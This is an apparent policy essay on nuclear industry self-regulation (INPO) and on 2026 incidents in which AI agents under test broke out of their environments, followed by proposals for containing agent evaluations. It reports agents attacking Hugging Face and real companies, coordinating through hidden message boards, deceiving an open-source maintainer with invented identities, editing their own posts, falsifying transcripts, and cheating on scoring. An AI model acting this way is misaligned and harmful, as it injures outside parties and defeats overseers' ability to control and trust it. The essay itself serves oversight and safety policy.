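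Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because a plant earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The article also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

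These figures mostly measure reliability, which overlaps with safety but can also conflict with it. A plant that postpones cleaning and repairs, as Davis-Besse did, may produce more electricity for a while.

The absence of another meltdown is better evidence about safety. Wallace notes that American reactors had run for a combined 400 years before Three Mile Island without a major accident. If accidents had continued at one every 400 reactor-years, a fleet of about 100 reactors would have had one roughly every four years. A single accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but luck is unlikely to explain more than four decades without another. The plants became safer, and INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

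### Secrecy

INPO's defenders think confidentiality is essential to its success. It lets chief executives criticise one another bluntly, and plant staff admit mistakes to visiting peers, without worrying that what they say will appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The fear of lawsuits is reasonable, since Peach Bottom's other owners sued Philadelphia Electric over the shutdown. Publishing the grades might also tempt INPO to soften them, because a bad one could then hurt the whole industry's reputation.

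However, the people who live near a plant bear some of the risk and cannot see what INPO has found. In September 1988 the governor of Pennsylvania ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to hand over files on Peach Bottom, after failing for months to persuade the company to release information. The company appealed, and the state gained access to confidential material only through an agreement in February 1989. Greenpeace has criticised INPO for having "no public transparency" and for failing to prevent the damage at Davis-Besse. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with good grades are safer.

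Pate's criticisms of Peach Bottom did not stay confidential. He wanted the insurer, the other owners and the NRC to read them, and they became public around the time Austin resigned. Three years of private criticism had failed by then, so publicity may have helped to remove the executives.

On balance, secrecy seems acceptable as long as a public regulator inspects the same plants and publishes what it finds. Otherwise, the public would have to take the industry's word for its safety. INPO could also release grades after a decade or so, which would let researchers test them without embarrassing current managers.

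### What the oil industry left out

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the worst offshore oil spill in American history. William Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill, wanted the oil industry to have a body like INPO, "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010).

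The commission had seen serious accidents in industries without that backing. Electric utilities helped to block regulation of toxic coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan instead. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died on the job at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. Differences in regulation may explain much of this gap, because European regulators required companies to show that they had a complete system for managing safety, and the United States did not require this until September 2010.

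The commission also warned against relying on the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied for the industry. An industry representative said that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already do. The government had then adopted many of them as regulations.

In 2011 the offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute (API). The centre accredits outside firms to audit its members' safety systems and shares lessons among companies. It lacks the most forceful parts of INPO's system: inspection teams of its own that include staff from other companies, grades shown to rival chief executives, and an insurer that expects membership. Unlike INPO, it is also not separate from the industry's lobbyists.

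The oil industry would have had trouble copying INPO in full. Ellis points out that nuclear utilities use nearly identical technology, mostly serve separate regions, and have few commercial secrets to protect from one another. Oil companies compete for the same fields and may not want a rival's engineers on their rigs. They also rely on contractors for much of the dangerous work, so an inspector would have to examine several companies to judge the safety of one well.

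### The new reactor companies

INPO now faces a similar difficulty within its own industry. Dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor, and many are start-ups that have never run a reactor. Camacho found in April 2026 that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, possibly within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors.

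Some of this reluctance is reasonable. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and a company with a design but no reactor has little for a team of 20 to inspect. INPO is also expensive and controlled by established utilities, which Devanney suspects are not keen to welcome competitors. INPO has invited the newcomers to join a committee that advises it on new plants. In April, eleven suppliers were in its programme, and it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

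The newcomers and the older utilities are still hostages in Rees's sense, because an accident at a small experimental reactor could turn the public against all of them. But a start-up racing to finish its first reactor may worry more about running out of money than about the industry's reputation in ten years. It could free-ride on the trust that INPO's members have built. POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five reactor designs had achieved a sustained chain reaction since June, so there is less time to settle the matter than there was in the spring.

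Insurers may eventually push the start-ups to join INPO, since they use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The NRC is less likely to push them. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. That argument is weakest for companies that have not joined INPO. The experience at Peach Bottom suggests that even members take INPO's warnings more seriously when the NRC is willing to close a plant.

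*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator Roundtable Summary*, the Center on Global Energy Policy's account of a February 2026 meeting, lists INPO among the organisations that could publicly support a strong and independent NRC. INPO depends on the NRC, but public support would be awkward for a body that has always kept out of advocacy and delivers its criticism in private.

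## The agent testing incidents of 2026

When an American nuclear plant has a near miss, INPO passes the lesson to other operators without naming the plant. Companies that test AI agents had no such arrangement in the spring of 2026. In April, an Anthropic model broke into an outside organisation's computer systems during a test in an environment run by the evaluator Irregular. In May, a Google model broke into three companies during another Irregular test that had the same fault. Anthropic and Google found out in late July.

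Two other organisations also discovered accidents that month. At OpenAI, agents escaped from an environment that was meant to be closed. Irregular had mistakenly left its test environments connected to the internet. Britain's AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and some of them used the connection against strangers. These failures need different remedies. OpenAI needed stronger barriers, Irregular needed to check that its barriers were in place, and AISI needed to limit what its agents could do online.

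### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test, on several models with reduced safeguards. It had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, according to the company, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave one another messages, and from 8 July they reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws.

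Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, later examined the agents' records and counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the improvised message board and about 700 that joined an attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off a cheat as a real solution. They expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

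On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were involved. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. The next day, the two companies compared their findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same intruder. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

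OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team made repairs and let hacking tests resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Before Three Mile Island, the engineers' warning about the stuck valve in Ohio similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

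After the discovery, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the model that did most of the damage. Whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, it now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. Alerts also do little good if the person who receives them lets the run continue, as happened in June.

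### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular typically runs thousands of simulated attacks before a model's release. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers made up a name for the company and failed to notice that a real website used it. They told the models where on Irregular's own network to find the fictional target. In most runs the models stayed on that network, but in a few they targeted the real website instead.

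Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models had been told they had no internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the organisation with the matching name and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In a third scenario, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

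Similar incidents at Irregular involved models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed another company's internal systems. Meta blamed Irregular for the open connection, according to CTV News.

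Anthropic describes the error as both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a source as saying that Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that usually had internet access. If so, each side could have assumed that the other had taken care of the safeguards.

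Irregular disabled the faulty test and checked its logs. It has set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment and is adding manual review. It also plans to keep rechecking the fictional names in its tests, because someone can register a matching domain after a test is built. Anthropic paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them after asking the evaluators to accept new safety practices.

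### AISI's deliberate internet access

On 25 July AISI began a routine comparison of two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models on them 122 times in total and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

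That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

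AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but some had a limited effect. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to Willison's (2026) description of a diagram in AISI's technical report. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only people's alertness prevented something worse.

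AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day, after notifying GitHub, which hosts the project. It also contacted others affected.

AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, after tightening internet controls, adding monitoring that runs during tests, and reconsidering test design. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default for these tests.

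### How each discovery led to the next

| Test | When agents acted | When the operator or developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test | Hugging Face attack, 10–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models at Irregular | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | No date given | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta model at Irregular | No date given | Late July | 5 August |
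| Google model at Irregular | May | Late July | 18 September |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Most of these discoveries depended on an earlier one. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI recognise its own agents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its old test runs on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the same day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It could reach only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular then told the other laboratories. Without the first disclosure, the fault at Irregular might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

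Meta learned of its incident from Irregular and promised a full account once it finished investigating, according to Gizmodo. Meta confirmed the incident publicly on the day The Information reported it.

Google took the longest to disclose its incidents, confirming them only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company did not think the incidents required public disclosure. According to the *Journal*, as quoted by Willison, Google's reasons were that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Google contacted the affected companies so they could protect themselves, but because it did not tell the public, other evaluators could not learn how many laboratories had the same fault.

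Outsiders also found agent activity that did not come from tests. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging messages on public wikis, apparently while the company was training them. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents. A safety rule that applied only to evaluations would not cover such cases.

### What a rate below one in 10,000 means

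Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Even at a rate this low, incidents become likely when enough simulations are run. If the chance were exactly one in 10,000 and each run were independent, a test of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Ten such tests would produce five incidents on average, and the chance of having none would be less than 1%.

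The runs share faults, so they are not fully independent. Four of the six bad runs that Anthropic found affected the same organisation. At OpenAI and AISI, agents also used what earlier agents had left for them, so one failure made others more likely.

The rate also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes many runs in environments that did not have Irregular's fault. AISI's rate was one in 12, but its test was small and gave agents open internet access and, in some runs, badly written instructions. None of these figures predicts how often an agent will misbehave in another test.

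Rare incidents are also hard to find by spot checks. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six bad runs. At Irregular, the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, so someone who read only the beginning would have missed it.

### What the operators think went wrong

AISI had continued to allow open internet access as models improved. Models with safety training had not seemed to need a specific instruction to avoid deceiving people, so AISI did not give agents one. OpenAI had designed its network restrictions around the dangers it knew about at the time. Both relied on judgements that had probably been reasonable for weaker models.

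Irregular's mistake affected four laboratories because they all used it as a contractor. They had good reasons to share a contractor, since outside partners can offer a wider range of tests than a company could build alone, as Anthropic points out. Sharing also meant that Irregular could warn every affected customer within days of learning about the problem. But Anthropic later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly, and had little else in place to stop an agent if it was not.

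The monitoring was poorly suited to the tests. AISI's alert came from general network security, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not in the tests that led to the attack. Irregular explains that ordinary security software is little help because, in a hacking test, nearly everything an agent is supposed to do looks like an attack. A useful monitor has to distinguish targets within the test's scope from those outside it.

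Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a test. It does not blame this deadline for the accidents, but nobody could carefully read thousands of long transcripts in that time.

Impossible tasks made the incidents worse. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198 that no model had solved. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by leaving the intended scope. In two of the three Anthropic scenarios, the models looked elsewhere after failing to reach the fictional target. An agent that cannot solve a task may keep trying other approaches for hours, so checking that tasks are solvable improves safety as well as scoring accuracy.

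### Misaligned models or badly designed tests?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and its models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it conflicted with the company's intentions. Irregular, by contrast, argues that the incidents in its own tests reveal nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website had such poor security that most leading models could have broken in. Willison considers AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had given agents internet access and turned off the filters against hacking.

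Some evidence suggests that the test setups contributed to the incidents. OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic's models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and hacking tests often contain realistic details. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that both companies' models seemed to be pursuing their assigned tasks rather than goals of their own.

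However, an agent can do serious harm while pursuing an assigned task. AISI never told its agent to invent people and deceive a maintainer. In some runs, agents went beyond what they were allowed to do even though they had the instructions to solve the task properly. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, around 11 July, more than 90% quickly took part and a few refused.

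Anthropic's three models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, as Google's model did. If the environment alone explained the behaviour, the models should have acted more alike, although these were not controlled comparisons.

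Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents in about a month, and the later explanation fits the evidence better. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By 31 August it was blaming both weak operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

An experiment that Anthropic published with it suggests how the two explanations may be connected. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Training on badly designed tasks can therefore teach a model to behave in ways that become dangerous when a test is also badly designed. Anthropic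 suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to its own incidents but has not shown that they did.

The companies have an interest in how people interpret the incidents. Irregular depends on AI laboratories for business, so it has a reason not to criticise their models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people were ready to face the implications of the Hugging Face attack; its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. An evaluator can improve its containment without settling how to interpret the incidents. AISI thinks containment should work even if a model tests its limits.

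Outside reviewers could help to settle it, but they have had limited access so far. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company and received more than a thousand transcripts. They could not investigate the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how the company had handled the warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report mentions anything important that was removed. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why OpenAI let the tests continue. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers checked, so investigators cannot assume that an agent's own record is complete.

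The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. In August, Anthropic and AISI both said they planned to have METR review their own incidents.

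## Rules for running dangerous agent tests

The organisations behind the summer's incidents first changed their own procedures. Governments and industry groups have also published guidance, but it is voluntary, and the organisation that runs a test still does most of the checking.

### The pause at AISI

AISI had promised to change its internet controls, monitoring and test design before it resumed its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October it reported that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security agency. It called this the first phase and said it could resume "most" evaluations, so it is unclear whether the riskiest were among them. Results from its hardest simulated network appeared in early December, so it has clearly run some demanding hacking tests since.

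The most important change is to internet access. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but had not used them in the hacking tests, where an agent could do the most damage outside the test environment.

AISI also said in August that it was searching its past tests for similar behaviour. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project. It is unclear how far METR's planned review of the incident has got, so the public mostly has to rely on AISI's claim that the new controls work. AISI exists partly because companies' claims about their own models need outside checks, and AISI's own tests need them for the same reason.

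### Guidance from governments

The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would not have prevented the incidents. It excludes tests of agents, adversarial tests of a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The network started with simpler, automatically graded tests because new evaluators are likely to run those first. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents, but have given no date.

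The American *Key Practices* of October cover preparing for and responding to control incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November, is the closest thing to a rulebook for the tests themselves. It covers tests of hacking ability in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It is written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which is sensible because at OpenAI in June it was on-call staff who advised letting a suspicious run continue.

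In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It also observes that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Rules that apply only to evaluations would miss those risks.

The White House finished designing voluntary tests of models' hacking ability in early August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official gave no immediate details of the measures or of how the government would report results. Such tests may show how dangerous a model is, but without rules for running them, they could also create the same hazards as the summer's tests. Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in both the laboratories' security practices and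 AI regulation in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI promised a review of the Hugging Face incident and meetings with the rest of the industry. It published the review's findings on 26 August, with a technical report and a link to the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Maundrill (2026) had reported a week earlier, in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, that the company was already strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models. It is unclear whether the industry meetings took place, and outsiders may be unable to tell because companies can meet in private.

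The status of the white paper that Irregular promised is also unclear. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that Irregular was working with others in the security industry on new standards. These standards could have a wide effect because at least four large AI companies have used Irregular's tests.

The safety practices that Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to follow may have more force than any of the government guidance, because an evaluator that refuses can lose access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and probably the work. However, these practices apply only to tests of Anthropic's models.

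The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works on a different problem: how companies warn one another. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The first participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information they may share: flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples.

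The agreement is a poor fit for the fault at Irregular, because a test environment with an open internet connection is not clearly a flaw in a model, a threat to one, or a dangerous ability. Irregular is also not one of the six companies, although it passed Anthropic's warning to the other laboratories. The Forum wants to add more AI developers and explore sharing with governments. Including the contractors that run tests for several developers at once would also help.

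| Rules | Whom or what they cover | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's new controls | AISI's own tests | AISI, with an outside review of the July incident planned |
| OpenAI's new controls | OpenAI's own training and tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's conditions | Outside evaluators testing its unreleased models | Anthropic, which can withhold the models |
| International network's guidance | Outside evaluators, but not their tests of agents | Each evaluator itself |
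| US *Key Practices* | Preparation for control incidents and the response to them | Each organisation itself |
| Australian guidance | Organisations testing AI for hacking ability | Each organisation itself |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Safety information shared among six AI developers | The members |

### What the controls require

The documents differ in detail but lead to much the same controls.

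Testers should give an agent internet access only when they have a reason to, and that reason should determine how much access it gets. An agent may need to download tools, but some sites that offer them also let visitors create accounts, post messages and submit code, as AISI's agent did on GitHub. A list of permitted websites may therefore be too loose unless it also limits what the agent can do on each one.

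The scope of the test should be in writing. Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, points out that AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. Clear instructions might have helped, but the Australian Signals Directorate cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. The people and software watching the test can still use a written scope to check which targets the agent may attack.

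Live monitoring means watching an agent while it works and, ideally, blocking an action before it takes effect. In July AISI relied on general security software, which raised the alarm when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's new monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside the scope as they happen. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Claims Journal. An agent can do a lot in that time, so alerts cannot replace barriers that prevent harmful actions.

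Monitoring may also become less reliable. A typical monitor is another AI agent that reads the first agent's actions and its written reasoning about them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening. Evaluators should therefore keep ordinary network alarms, which do not depend on what an agent writes about its reasoning.

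Stop conditions define in advance what will end a test. The Australian guidance asks organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to give agents short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. When AISI stopped its runs in July, it also cut off internal access to its most capable models. Under OpenAI's new rule, pausing is the default response to a severe alert.

If an agent escapes its test environment, the people it affected need to know. AISI briefed the NCSC on the day it discovered the incident. Before publishing its report, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had interacted with.

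The Frontier Model Forum's brief helps explain why a single notice is not enough. It distinguishes information sharing, in which organisations exchange lessons, from incident reporting, in which they formally notify a government body, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage, and involves the people affected. Google's private warnings to the companies its model had broken into were part of incident response, but did not give other evaluators the lesson.

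The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings, because too many minor reports could make serious ones easy to miss. It also worries that companies will share less if sharing a problem automatically creates a duty to report it. NIH's draft biosafety policy tries to solve the same problem by not punishing laboratories for most near misses they report. But the Forum's members have an interest in narrow reporting duties, so they should not be the only ones deciding what counts as minor. By some definitions, for example, the attempt to plant malicious code during AISI's test was only a near miss.

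### Realism against containment

For a generation, technology firms have cut their sandboxes off from the internet so that software under test cannot harm anyone else. Some evaluators now argue that AI agents need controlled internet access during tests. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, said in a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal that a test should come "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

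An agent in a closed sandbox cannot look up a software flaw or download a tool halfway through an attack, as a human attacker can, so it may fail at something it could do outside. The developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. A closed test can therefore be safer for outsiders while it runs but leave them less safe after the release.

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, made a similar complaint about capture-the-flag hacking exercises, explaining that they are not complex enough and rarely include defenders watching the network. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic connections and defensive software. The international network also advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as practical, and notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires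 evaluations to show that their results hold outside the test.

Lahav is probably right that closed tests understate what some models can do, although he doesn't estimate by how much. Evaluators can address this without giving agents access to the open internet. They can make the simulated target more realistic and copy many of the tools the agents need into the sandbox.

Simulated targets can be very hard to attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, as a well-defended imitation of a company network in which the designers planted no route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models still broke in without human help.

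AISI has also tried removing real systems from a test. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the computers and websites around the agent, so nothing it did affected real systems. This let the testers safely turn off the filters against hacking. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

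This method works well for finding out what an agent will try, but less well for what it can achieve. When a language model makes up a computer's replies, the test cannot show that an attack would work on real software. Agents may also realise that they are in a test and behave differently. In an experiment AISI published in April, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures.

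A live connection puts outsiders at risk, so testers should use one only for questions they cannot answer with a realistic range or a simulation.

### One test under a graded scheme

Deciding each test from scratch takes time and can lead to inconsistent decisions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The idea comes from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and from laboratory biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents.

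The proposal leaves the levels to the agencies, so the grades in this example are invented. Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model can steal a file from a simulated company network. The developer has turned off the model's filters against hacking, and its previous model completed a similar attack. The evaluator plans 500 runs and asks for internet access so the agents can download tools.

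A test's grade depends on whether the model, or a close predecessor, has completed an attack with many steps, and whether the testers have weakened the model's safeguards. A test is grade 1 if neither is true, grade 2 if one is, and grade 3 if both are, as they are here.

The scheme does not rely on an estimate of how likely an accident is, because past rates differ too widely to give a useful one. At Irregular's upper limit of one incident in 10,000 runs, 500 runs would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one incident, but at the rate in AISI's July test, about 41 of the 500 would go wrong.

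| Step | What existing documents provide | Illustrative decision for this test |
|---|---|---|
| List the dangers | The Australian guidance asks how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access | The list includes posting code in public and attacking a real company with the fictional company's name |
| Set the grade | The American proposal calls for hazard levels but does not define them | Grade 3 |
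| Check the task | AISI now checks that agents can solve tasks by the intended route | A member of staff completes the attack first |
| Decide on internet access | AISI requires a justification | Refused, and the evaluator copies the tools into the sandbox |
| Write the scope | The Australian guidance warns against relying on prompts alone | The instructions list the permitted machines, and the network blocks all others |
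| Watch and stop | AISI monitors runs live, and the Australian guidance asks for rehearsed shutdowns | Staff review the first 20 runs before starting the rest, and any contact with an outside address stops every run |
| Give notice | AISI notified GitHub and other affected parties | The evaluator warns anyone affected, and the developer, within 24 hours |

One run going wrong can be reason enough to stop every run, because agents can build on what other agents have left behind, as they did at OpenAI and AISI.

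The evaluator might want internet access to test whether the agent can find tools for itself, which is a better reason than convenience. A senior manager could then let the agent read a short list of websites through a filter that blocks uploads and new accounts, with someone on duty throughout. Some risk would remain, because an agent can send information out by including it in the web address it requests. The evaluator should also run the test without internet access first. If the agent succeeds, the evaluator may not need to run the test with access.

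### When the grade goes out of date

In 1976, biologists could look up the containment an experiment required by the source of its DNA, which they knew before they started. Evaluators often test an AI model because nobody knows what it can do, so they have to base the containment grade on earlier models. That grade will be too low whenever a new model is much more capable. A cautious scheme would assign each new model the highest plausible grade until the first test results are available.

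Those earlier results go out of date quickly. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. If the length doubled every four months, it would nearly triple in the six months the American proposal allows for publishing its levels.

The top of a scale can also stop being useful. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became only the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. By 2 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built, according to Kovacs (2026) in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. If the highest grade required beating that range, it could not distinguish between those two models or show how much more dangerous the next one was.

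The grade also has to apply to the whole setup, because a better harness or a larger budget can make the same model more dangerous. Otherwise an evaluator could reuse an old grade for a much more powerful agent.

The barriers are a harder problem because a capable agent may look for faults in them. OpenAI's agents got out through software flaws that nobody had known about. Bacteria do not look for faults, so an airtight cabinet holds a dangerous bacterium about as well as a harmless one, but a sandbox can become less secure as models improve, even if its operators change nothing. If a scheme assigns fixed safeguards to each grade, evaluators would have to keep testing those safeguards against the latest models. AISI's published benchmark for measuring whether agents can break out of sandboxes could help.

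These problems are a reason to make grades temporary rather than to abandon them. A grade could expire after a few months, or immediately if the model, harness, budget or network access changed or an incident exposed a new danger. The evaluator would then have to stop testing until someone had reviewed the grade. With an expiry date, AISI would have had to reconsider its old judgement about internet access. But expiry dates would also cause delays, and an evaluator with two or three days to finish a test would be tempted to renew the old grade without much thought.

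## Independent evaluators' terms of access, payment and publication

The company that built a model chooses the evaluator, decides when testing starts and which versions the evaluator sees, and usually has some control over what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators that have two or three days to finish a test rarely chose that deadline. An evaluator can refuse the terms, but the company can then ask a less demanding one.

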